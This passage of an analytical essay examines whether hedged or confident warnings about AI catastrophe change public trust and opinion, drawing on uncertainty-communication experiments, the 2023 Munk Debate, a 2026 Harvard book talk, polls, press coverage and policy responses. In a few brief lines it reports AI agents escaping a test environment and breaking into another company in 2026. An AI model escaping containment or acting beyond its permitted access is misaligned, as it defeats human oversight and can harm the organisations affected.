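Psychologists have tested the effects of expressing confidence more carefully on other subjects. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only the estimate, for example that 1,484,000 people were unemployed. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third saw the estimate with a sentence saying it was somewhat uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

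The range hardly affected trust in the number. People who saw it rated their trust at 4.31 on average, compared with 4.52 for people who saw the estimate alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The vague sentence lowered the rating to 3.51, a fall of three quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for one sentence. It also slightly reduced trust in the writers of the report, though that effect did not appear when the researchers repeated the experiment. Doubling or halving the width of the range made little difference. People's existing opinions on contested subjects such as climate change did not change how they reacted to the uncertainty.

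Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and some also saw a range of 10% to 34%. Seeing the range only slightly reduced trust in the number and did not affect trust in the people who produced it, even though the range is wider than Hinton's 10 to 20%. Telling participants only that the figure was uncertain, without giving a range, reduced trust in both. A second experiment with 2,309 Britons, some of whom read projections of future deaths, found much the same pattern.

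Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons came to a similar conclusion about advisers in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018). In 11 studies, people received advice about an uncertain event before making their own forecast. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but they did not mind advisers who gave a probability or a range, or who said one outcome was more likely than another. Gaertig and Simmons concluded that advisers gain from speaking confidently but not from claiming false certainty. This fits Soares's advice to speak without embarrassment, and it suggests that a speaker can be confident and still give a probability of 15%.

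The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* covers older American research on how people react when a government gives a range for an environmental health risk. Across those studies, between 25% and 49% of participants took the range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. A speaker who hedges may therefore gain some listeners and lose others, even if the average response hardly changes.

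In *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* (2020), Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that error ranges and probabilities usually had positive effects on audiences or none, while disagreement among experts usually had negative effects. This is a problem for both Bengio's and Hinton's warnings, because they can choose how to express their own uncertainty but cannot stop journalists from also quoting experts who disagree, such as LeCun.

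### Does this carry over to an unprecedented catastrophe?

The ranges in these experiments came from known methods applied to things people count, such as unemployment and hospital admissions. Even a projection of COVID-19 deaths starts from last week's deaths. Hinton's 10 to 20% looks like such a range, and listeners may trust it as much, but he says nobody knows how to produce a sensible estimate. Kerr and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a number from uncertainty about the quality of the evidence behind it. Their experiments tested the first kind, while Hinton and Bengio mostly admit to the second.

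On this evidence, Bengio's usual way of speaking seems more likely than Hinton's to reduce trust. He gives no probability and argues that nobody can rule out disaster, which resembles the vague statements that reduced trust in these experiments. But he is clear about the need to act, and the experiments didn't test a warning that combined vague odds with a clear call to act. Kerr and colleagues also suggest that audiences may forgive uncertainty about the future more readily, because they don't blame the expert for it. They found little difference between present and projected figures, but projecting deaths over the coming weeks is very different from forecasting human extinction.

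The outcome in nearly all of this research is trust, and a trusted speaker does not always change minds the most. Suppose a listener thinks the risk is $x$, hears a speaker give the figure $s$, and moves some fraction $w$ of the way towards it:

$$\text{new estimate} = x + w\,(s - x)$$

A sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and moves halfway towards a hedged speaker's estimate of 15% ends up at 8%. If a confident speaker says 95%, she reaches 8% by moving only 7.4% of the way. The confident speaker can therefore have about a seventh of the hedged speaker's influence and still alarm her just as much. For someone who starts at 24%, the average in the polls, the hedged speaker's 15% is reassuring.

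By this reasoning, MIRI could lose a good deal of trust and still change opinions. The model fails if an extreme claim makes listeners ignore the speaker entirely, because $w$ is then zero and their opinions don't change. The value of $w$ could even become negative if they start to distrust everyone who raises the subject, as some of MIRI's critics fear. Most respondents in the polls did not change their opinions at all after reading an argument, so a value of zero is plausible.

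### An experiment that would settle it

A fair test would change only the sentences about the odds and keep the messenger, the explanation of the danger and the request for action the same. It would also have to vary the stated probability separately from the speaker's confidence in it, because the real warnings differ in both.

| Probability of catastrophe | Speaker is sure of the estimate | Speaker admits that it is a guess |
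|---|---|---|
| About 15% | "The evidence puts the chance at 15%." | closest to Hinton |
| About 95% | closest to Yudkowsky and Soares | "My guess is 95%, but nobody knows." |

A fifth group would read Bengio's version, in which people should act because nobody knows the odds. A sixth would read something unrelated. The differences between versions of one warning are probably small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups, the study would need about 1,570 people in each, or about 9,400 across all six, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

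Researchers should record each reader's estimate of the risk, trust in the speaker, and support for safety tests and for a worldwide halt. They should also ask readers to rank AI among other political issues, and offer them a real chance to write to a representative. They would need to repeat the questions a month later, because immediate reactions may not last. Random assignment would also improve on surveys at public events. Kestin and Soares, for example, surveyed a Harvard audience before and after a talk on AI risk but had no comparison group.

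Half the readers in each group should then see a sceptic's reply, like the one Jensen Huang has already made to Hinton's number. A firm 95% might raise concern the most until someone challenges it, while an admitted guess gives a critic less to attack. If so, the hedged warning would look stronger in public debate even though it looked weaker in a single reading. If the firm warning also held up against the reply, MIRI would have much better evidence for blunt speech than a list of endorsements.

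## Audience votes before and after public events

Organisers of two public events polled listeners before and after they heard a warning of AI catastrophe. In June 2023 Bengio argued his hedged case at a debate in Toronto, and his side lost a little support. In March 2026 Soares presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard, and listeners on average became more worried. Soares's more confident warning seems to have done better, but the events differed in many other ways.

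### The Munk Debate

The Munk Debates are a Toronto series in which two teams debate a motion in front of a paying audience. The motion on 22 June 2023 was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had led that spring's call for a pause in AI development, spoke for it. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it.

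The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed all four for The Hub (2023) just before the debate. Bengio told him that once AI smarter than people is easily accessible, it is "almost certain" that somebody malicious or misguided will instruct it in ways that could lead to major catastrophes. He said researchers might find the missing ingredients for such AI in a few years or in decades, "but can we take a chance?" Even a wait of 20 years would worry him, because governments have had decades to act on climate change and have done little. He makes the same argument in his FAQ.

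According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, an automatic summary of the recording, Bengio opened by saying that the brain is a biological machine, that there is no scientific reason people could not build one as clever, and that he had yet to hear a convincing argument against worrying. LeCun answered that science-fiction scenarios are impossible to disprove, but that the risk is negligible because engineers will build AI in stages and make each stage safe before starting the next, as they did with jet engines. Bengio replied that there is clear evidence that AI systems are improving, but none of a teapot flying between Jupiter and Saturn. Global News reports that he also called for regulation because people with malicious intentions could use AI with "dire consequences".

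Mitchell called the fears unfounded speculation. She compared them to baseless claims about the risks of vaccines, and said they could deprive people of the benefits of AI and distract from present harms such as disinformation. In her interview, she told Griffiths that the only plausible route to disaster was a person misusing AI, and that society's many layers of protection would probably stop it.

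The debaters disagreed widely about the risk of catastrophe. Tegmark put it above 10%, LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping people out, and Mitchell thought it negligible but would not give a number. Karl von Wendt, who campaigns on AI risk and sympathised with Bengio's side, wrote in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) that Bengio had put it at 10 to 50%. A commenter who was evidently Bengio corrected him, explaining that the figure was the chance of superhuman AI, not of catastrophe, and that it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

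### Why the smaller side won

Before the debate, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against, and 92% said they might change their minds. The organisers' results page, *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (Munk Debates, 2023), records a 3-point swing against the motion and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. The final count was 64% for and 36% against, according to a reader of von Wendt's post who copied it from the page.

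Nearly two thirds of the voters still agreed with Bengio and Tegmark after the debate. They lost because the winner of a Munk Debate is the side that gains votes between the two polls, regardless of which side has more. This rule stops a team from winning merely because the audience already agreed with it, but it makes winning harder for a team that starts with a large majority. If 9% of each camp had switched sides, Bengio and Tegmark would have lost 6 points and gained 3, a net loss of 3 points that matches the official result, even though each team would have converted the same share of its opponents.

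The second vote was also unreliable. Von Wendt writes that the voting system seems to have broken down at the end of the evening, so the organisers asked for votes by email, and he did not know how many people replied. If half of the motion's supporters and 57% of its opponents had answered the email, support would have dropped from 67% to 64% without anybody changing their mind. The recording gave the second vote as 61% to 39%, which the organisers later revised. A week later, Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* gave the other side's gain as 4 points instead of the official 3, a difference that may be due only to rounding. In 2018, the series had to withdraw a result after a technical error made it look as if the political strategist Steve Bannon had won over his audience.

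In a news item six days after the AI debate, Munk Debates (2023) wrote that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. That figure is the net shift, the difference between the numbers who moved each way, so the share who changed their minds could be much higher, as with the 9% in the example above. A yes-or-no vote also misses changes of degree. Somebody whose estimate of the risk fell from 50% to 10% could still think that AI poses a threat and vote for the motion both times.

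Von Wendt, who admits to being "heavily biased", thought that Bengio and Tegmark had much better arguments but were hurt by holding almost identical views. LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was possible, so he came across as moderate next to Mitchell. Von Wendt suggested pairing Bengio with someone like Yudkowsky, whose more extreme position would make Bengio's look moderate by comparison. He called this reasoning highly speculative, and a single debate cannot test it. But if he is right, a confident warning could make a hedged one more persuasive even to listeners who reject the confident one, and a head-to-head comparison of the two framings would not detect that effect.

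### The Harvard book talk

Soares spoke at Harvard on 11 March 2026, in a series of public talks on science books. He summarised the book's case in about 13 minutes, talked with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, for about 35, and took audience questions for another 13. Kestin prompted Soares to explain the argument further and raised objections collected beforehand from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that language models learn from human writing and may therefore better understand human goals.

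The audience answered the same anonymous survey before and after the event. Of about 180 people present, 129 answered the first time and 113 the second, and Kestin and Soares could match both responses for 89 people. Respondents estimated the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies develop AI largely unimpeded, choosing from seven ranges that ran from under 5% to above 95%.

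The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% if each range counts as its midpoint. This overstates the change, as the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. A median depends only on the middle answer, so it can jump, as it did in the AI Impacts surveys, when a few people in the middle move up.

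The share of listeners who were very or completely confident in their estimates also rose, from 17% to 28%, and people who raised their estimates tended to gain confidence. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that listeners had really updated their beliefs. It could equally mean that an hour with a confident speaker makes people more confident, whether or not they have better grounds for it.

The second survey also contained a question about how much people had already heard of the argument that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence.

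| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Same | Lowered estimate | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

The one remaining person had heard nothing about it before and raised their estimate. Newcomers and experts had started with similar estimates, so the gap between them developed during the event.

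The simplest explanation is that the newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time, while the others had already taken them into account. One of von Wendt's commenters described the same effect at the Munk Debate, saying that LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points but that the commenter had moved towards Bengio because LeCun and Mitchell had said only things the commenter already knew. If this explanation is right, newcomers might have moved just as far in the other direction after an hour with LeCun. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts could get more out of the objections raised in the conversation, but they stress that only two of the ten moved, which could easily be chance.

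Several things could have inflated the overall rise. The authors were the speaker and the moderator, so neither was a neutral judge. Some listeners may have felt they ought to give a higher answer after a talk on why AI will kill everyone, although the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the share who raised their estimates would drop from 33% to 22%, and the average rise from about 6 points to about 4.

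### Comparing the two events

| | Toronto, June 2023 | Harvard, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers giving the warning | Bengio and Tegmark | Soares |
| Opposition | two scientists on stage | objections from the moderator |
| Question | for or against the motion | probability, if companies are largely unimpeded |
| Before | 67% for | average 50.5% |
| After | 64% for | average 56.9% |
| Who answered the second time | an unknown number, by email | 89 people who had also answered the first time |

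The presence of opponents is probably the most important difference between the two events. In Toronto, two well-known scientists, LeCun and Mitchell, had as much time as Bengio and Tegmark to argue that the danger was negligible. At Harvard, Kestin raised objections to Soares's talk, but nobody set out to prove Soares wrong. Counterarguments seemed to lower people's estimates in the small polls on eleven short arguments, so the presence of LeCun and Mitchell could explain why opinion fell in Toronto and rose at Harvard, whatever the tone of the warning.

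The results are also in different units, because the Munk audience voted on a motion and the Harvard audience estimated a risk. One way to convert the Harvard estimates into rough votes is to count everyone who put the risk at 40% or more. That group grew from 57% to 65%, a gain for Soares of 8 points, or about seven people. But a listener who put the risk at 10% could also vote for the Munk motion, as Tegmark's own estimate suggests, and almost everybody at Harvard may have been above that level before Soares spoke.

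The Harvard result also doesn't show that Soares won people over to MIRI's policy, because the survey had no question about halting the development of superintelligence. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war rose from 93% before the talk to 96% after it, a difference of about two people. That wording comes verbatim from a 2023 statement that Bengio and Hinton signed, and someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely can accept it. The share who strongly agreed rose more clearly, from 73% to 85%.

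Both audiences chose to come, probably for different reasons. People who buy tickets to a debate expect to hear two sides, and most of the Toronto audience said beforehand that they were open to persuasion. The Harvard audience came to hear about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When students surveyed 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, only about 40% agreed with the statement on global priorities. People who find the book's title absurd or offensive, and whom a blunt warning is most likely to put off, mostly stayed at home. A hedged speaker would also have looked bad in front of the people who did come, since hearing Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% could only reassure listeners who already put the risk near 50%.

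Almost three years also separate the events. In June 2023, LeCun told The Hub's audience that developers would keep AI in a "sandbox", an isolated test environment, and turn it off if necessary, and that current language models would probably disappear within five years. By the time Harvard's audience voted, AI had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Both votes came before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, in which agents escaped a test environment, so LeCun's reassurance might persuade fewer people now.

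Neither event had a control group, so it is unknown how either audience would have answered after the other kind of warning. Still, 64% of those who voted again in Toronto supported the motion, which is some evidence that a hedged warning can hold a majority against capable critics. The Harvard survey is some evidence that a blunt warning does not drive away listeners who are already interested, since only 6 of 89 became less worried.

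## Opinion polls and press coverage

The audiences in Toronto and at Harvard had chosen to come. National pollsters survey a representative sample of a whole country, including many people who would never attend a talk on AI, but they cannot control which warnings respondents have heard. To find out whether worry rose after a particular warning, they have to ask the same question year after year. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI is rare. Two American series come closest to providing it.

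### Two repeated questions

The Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives these percentages for people who were more concerned than excited:

| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
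|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 31 |
| 2022 | 38 | 45 | 31 |
| 2023 | 52 | 59 | 46 |
| 2024 | 51 | 55 | 46 |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 | 51 |
| 2026 | 52 | 49 | 56 |

Concern jumped by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT and GPT-4 became familiar and Bengio and Hinton began to warn about catastrophe. Since then it has stayed between 50% and 52%, and differences that small could be due to chance. Pew ran surveys in June 2025, three months before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, and in June 2026, nine months after (Pew Research Center, 2026). If the book raised concern nationally, the effect was too small or too brief for Pew to detect. The 2026 survey ended on 28 June, too early to reflect the Hugging Face break-in or the resignations of September.

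Overall concern has stayed level only because it has risen by 10 points among Democrats and fallen by 10 among Republicans since 2023. Concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. An argument that persuaded people on its merits, whether hedged or blunt, would be unlikely to move the parties in opposite directions, so politics probably explains more of the change than anything the scientists said.

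Pew's question also covers much more than catastrophe. Job losses have been one of the main reasons for concern since 2021, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

The polling company YouGov asks Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

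| Date | Very or somewhat concerned | Warnings in the preceding months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | open letter calling for a pause |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | Hinton leaves Google; one-sentence statement on extinction |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% | Hinton repeats his fears on winning the Nobel Prize |
| March 2025 | 37% | Hinton gives 10–20% on BBC Radio 4 |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% | Hinton repeats the figure on CBS |

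Concern was highest in the first poll, YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), which came eight weeks before the one-sentence statement that Bengio and Hinton signed. By November, YouGov found slightly less concern. The 36% for late 2024 is from MarketingProfs, and the two later figures are from YouGov (2025). Hinton's Radio 4 interview in December 2024 made headlines around the world, but the polls before and after it differ by only one point.

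The rise from 37% to 43% is only just large enough to be unlikely by chance, since the June poll has a margin of error of about 4 points and the difference between two such polls has a margin of nearly 6. The fall from 46% to 36% is too large to be explained by chance, but some of it may be due to how YouGov asked the question. In April 2023 YouGov asked it last of three questions to 20,810 people, whereas the 2025 polls included many other questions about AI.

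*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* can't have caused any of this worry, because YouGov took the last of these polls before the book came out. In early 2026 YouGov changed the question to ask about "a technology" instead of AI, and 41% were concerned. The new wording covers AI and every other technology, so the figure should have been at least as high if the book had caused a surge. By September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives had gone from 45% to 44%.

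In Britain, the 2023 statement coincided more closely with a change in opinion. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) describes a sudden 10-point rise, after six years of tracking, in the share of people who considered AI a top threat to human survival. But ChatGPT had also become famous since the previous reading, so these figures don't show how much either contributed to the rise.

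Gallup (2026) found the same dip and recovery with a different question. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 30% in 2023 to 47%.

### Why some people rejected the 2023 statement

The one-sentence statement, which Kestin and Soares also put to their Harvard audience, ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but gives no probability. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities put it to Americans in 2023, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. The researchers then surveyed a new sample, in which about 31% disagreed, and sorted those people's explanations by theme, with some falling under more than one.

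| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI brings benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% |
| The fear is science fiction | 3% |

None of these themes concerns how sure the signatories were. Most people in the top row objected to ranking AI risk with the pandemics and nuclear war named in the statement. Someone who thinks nuclear war is more urgent could still want governments to test AI models. Respondents younger than the median age gave the reason in the top row more often than older ones (43% against 28%), perhaps because many of the comments named climate change.

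LeCun likes to compare fears of a takeover to science fiction, but only about ten people in the sample did so. The answer "not yet" was seven times as common. Many of these respondents seemed to think that nobody needed to worry about AI until it could kill everyone. Bengio's point about how long laws and treaties take addresses this view directly, and it does not depend on a probability. Hinton's 10 to 20% estimate does not address it unless he adds a date.

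The researchers warn that some reasons may be afterthoughts, since people are not always good at explaining their own opinions. The survey was also done before the agents' escape at OpenAI, which may have changed the minds of some people who trusted that humans would stay in control.

### Worry without urgency

Someone can be "concerned" about an outcome because it would be terrible, even if they think it very unlikely. A separate American survey asked about likelihood instead, and the researchers estimated that 9% of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. Both figures are well below the 36% to 46% who told YouGov they were concerned.

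Nor does expecting extinction make people treat AI as a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Of these, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Since 25% of all voters expected extinction and did not list AI, only about 7% of those who expected extinction listed it, hardly more than the 6% among all voters.

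That poll bears on the complaint that hedging weakens the call to act, because its voters had already accepted something close to Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion, and it made almost no difference to their priorities. They may have said "likely" without much thought, or, as the former PauseAI campaigner's critics might say, they may have seen nothing a voter could do about it.

Something similar happened in Britain in November 2023, when the government hosted a summit on AI safety and warnings about human survival filled the front pages. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that only 18% of Britons said they thought first of human survival when AI came up, while 50% thought of everyday matters such as jobs. The figures had hardly changed since the previous poll.

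### Coxon and Hubinger

The warning that finally reached a mass audience came from Jacob Coxon rather than from Bengio or Hinton. Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". NDTV Profit (2026) reports that he did not believe Anthropic or OpenAI was acting responsibly, and that he said AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still leads Anthropic's work on making AI follow human intentions, replied publicly that Coxon was correct.

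Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes Hubinger as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of that within a decade at over 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under control. By the time Axios published the story, Coxon's post had over 110 million views on X. The number of readers must be smaller, since X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, but few earlier statements about AI risk can have spread as widely.

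Many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or "fear marketing", because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market flotation that might value it at $2 trillion. Calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. The marketing charge does not fit Coxon, who attacked his employer as he left. It fits Hubinger a little better because he still worked there, but telling investors that the company has no plan for its central problem would be a strange way to promote it.

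Axios answered that the position was old. Hinton had put the risk at 10 to 20% for years, Elon Musk had gone as high as 20%, and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". This rules out the idea that Anthropic invented the fear for its flotation, though the company might still have found it convenient. The three figures also refer to different events. Amodei's bad outcome could fall well short of extinction, but a reader who sees the figures together will probably take them for estimates of the same thing.

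### What became of Hinton's hedge

Hinton appeared on the BBC's *Newsnight* the day after Coxon resigned. When Victoria Derbyshire asked him about the Anthropic forecast, he said "we don't know what's going to happen", because people had never created beings that might soon be smarter than themselves. He then called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and added, as NDTV quotes him, "But nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate."

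Derbyshire repeated the 10% back to him, he said "Yes", and she said "Wow... oh my God."

Her restatement gave the number accurately but left out his doubts on either side of it. The BBC's post on X began with the same short exchange, from her restatement to her exclamation. In its first paragraph, NDTV wrongly reported that Hinton had endorsed a prediction of *more than* 10%. 凤凰网's headline described a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity as no exaggeration.

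NDTV and NDTV Profit both put the number first and printed Hinton's reservations further down. Leaving out "nobody knows" at the top made the figure sound like a measurement, which gave critics something to attack. Jensen Huang soon called Hinton's numbers unscientific, which Hinton had more or less conceded on air. The omission did not necessarily make the danger sound greater than Hinton thinks it is, since an unknown risk may be above 10% as easily as below it, and his private estimate was once over 50%.

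The press treated Bengio's interview with AFP the following week similarly, though more mildly. He described the destruction of humanity as one possibility, added "That's an extreme", and said that even the shutdown of a banking system would be very serious. Headlines quoted his phrase "We're losing control", though the Times of Israel's *‘We’re losing control,’ AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urges public to be aware* included the word "extreme" in the summary beneath its headline. When a speaker gives no number for editors to put in a headline, they will use his most dramatic phrase instead.

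Axios offers an explanation for Derbyshire's reaction. In a laboratory, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, but people outside hear a safety alarm, as they would if Boeing's head of safety announced before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Hinton has little ground to object to this reading, since he makes the same comparison with his bus.

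A modest number can therefore shock an intelligent listener, which seems to weaken MIRI's argument that only a blunt forecast will wake people up. It is hard to say by how much, because nobody gave Derbyshire a figure of 95% to see whether she would be more alarmed or would stop believing her guest. Comparing the reactions to similar figures at different times is more informative. Hinton's 10 to 20% on Radio 4 in December 2024 did not move YouGov's poll series. Almost the same figure caused an uproar in September 2026, when it came from someone who still worked at Anthropic, two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company. The odds and the hedges had barely changed, and *Newsnight* put its question to Hinton because of what an Anthropic researcher had forecast. Journalists seem to respond far more to incidents, and to people who appear to be speaking against their own interests,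 than to a warning's stated confidence.

### The polls that followed

Pollsters reacted within hours, and on 10 September YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect (*Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human*, 2026). The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 Americans for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. According to the news agency Interfax, another 15% thought the risk very low, 7% saw none and 15% did not know.

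The press then restated these answers in stronger terms, as it had Hinton's. Politico added up the top three and wrote that 63% of Americans said AI could destroy humanity one day. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* changed what people thought possible into what they feared, and Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, changed fear into terror. The most common single answer was "moderate", which Hinton would probably choose too, given his own estimate. People who saw a moderate or significant risk outnumbered those who were almost certain of destruction by 46% to 17%. By that measure, the public's view during the panic was closer to Hinton's than to Yudkowsky and Soares's.

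In Politico's poll, 48% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and 31% opposed one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from 16 to 18 September, found that most people wanted AI companies to slow down, but very few wanted AI stopped, because they hoped for medical discoveries and thought the United States had to stay ahead of China. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four choices, and 47% wanted companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own, even after a summer in which agents had done so. MIRI's case is almost entirely about loss of control, the less common of these two fears.

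The polls that can be compared with an earlier reading give limited support to the idea that the September warnings raised public worry. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. With 1,277 respondents, a 3-point change could be due to chance. YouGov's jump among liberals is far too large for that, but the earlier reading is from 2023, so the change could have happened at any time in the following three years.

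Even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to any one cause. Within ten days Coxon resigned, Hinton went on *Newsnight*, and Amodei called for slower development, while Trump and the Democrats took opposite sides. Pollsters also ask about extinction most often when it is in the news, so the available polls will cover peaks more than quiet months. Fear of AI was already widespread for other reasons, such as jobs, electricity bills and data centres.

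The Reuters/Ipsos poll came closest to linking opinions to news. It asked people whether they had followed reports that the major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and 69% said they had. Comparing their answers with everyone else's would still not show whether the news influenced their opinions, because people who are already worried about AI are the most likely to follow news about it.

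## What governments and legislatures did

Only governments can impose the precautions that Bengio and Hinton want. Since 2023 the two men have asked officials for fairly specific measures, so their requests can be compared with what governments have done.

### Two public statements in 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, published the open letter that Bengio signed. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They gave no probability of disaster, but argued that nobody should develop powerful AI until people are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. Like Bengio, they put the burden of proof on developers. No laboratory paused, and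 no government imposed a moratorium. Hinton, who was still working for Google, did not sign.

Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger. A week later, in *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt and said governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing data centres. At a White House press briefing the next day, a Fox News reporter read out his prediction that everyone on Earth would die, and people in the room laughed.

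The one-sentence statement on extinction, published on 30 May, had a much better reception. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it along with Bengio and Hinton. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said his government was looking at the issue very carefully. In September Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her annual address to the European Parliament. Officials seem to have found the hedged warning easier to repeat than Yudkowsky's, but the two differed in more than tone. Company heads had endorsed the May statement, and agreeing with it did not commit anyone to take action.

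Sunak accepted the precautionary argument but put off legislation. In a speech in October 2023, he said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He added that some experts think this will never happen, but that the consequences would be very serious however uncertain the risk, which is close to Bengio's reasoning. He then asked how governments could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". Instead, he set up an institute to test AI models, now called the AI Security Institute, and held an international summit at Bletchley Park that November. There, 28 countries including the United States and China acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

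### Bengio's requests to the Senate

On 6 December 2023 Bengio took part in a US Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios". Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, acknowledged that anyone can be only so confident about dangers nobody has reproduced in a laboratory. But he said all the academic work he knew of pointed to catastrophe as "a distinct possibility, not a remote one". As in his FAQ, he wanted decision-makers to act despite their doubts.

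His main proposal was that governments treat a potentially dangerous system as unsafe until its developer proves otherwise, as they do with a new drug. The developer would have to prove this before fully training the system and before releasing it. The government could stop either step, and the regulator would hold a one-way off-switch.

However, a regulator cannot examine a system that must be approved before it is built. Bengio suggested estimating danger from the computing power used in training, with a threshold that regulators would adjust as methods improved. He also thought that governments should track where the most advanced models are, as they do with uranium, and that a regulator should decide whether a company may publish one. He proposed several government-funded non-profit laboratories in different democracies, so that if one AI went out of control, the others could help defend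 against it.

Very little of this became law. President Biden had already ordered companies to report very large training runs. Bengio welcomed this as a first step but noted that the order imposed no controls. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

The senators who ran the forum published a road map in May 2024 that recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation. They encouraged committees to define artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work), assess its likelihood and the size of its risks, and then base a policy on that analysis. Bengio, however, had asked the senators to act because nobody could make such an estimate reliably.

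### The evidence dilemma

After Bletchley, Bengio led a scientific assessment for governments, the *International AI Safety Report*. About 100 experts wrote the first full edition, published in January 2025, with advice from a panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. A second edition followed in February 2026. The experts summarise the evidence and make no policy recommendations.

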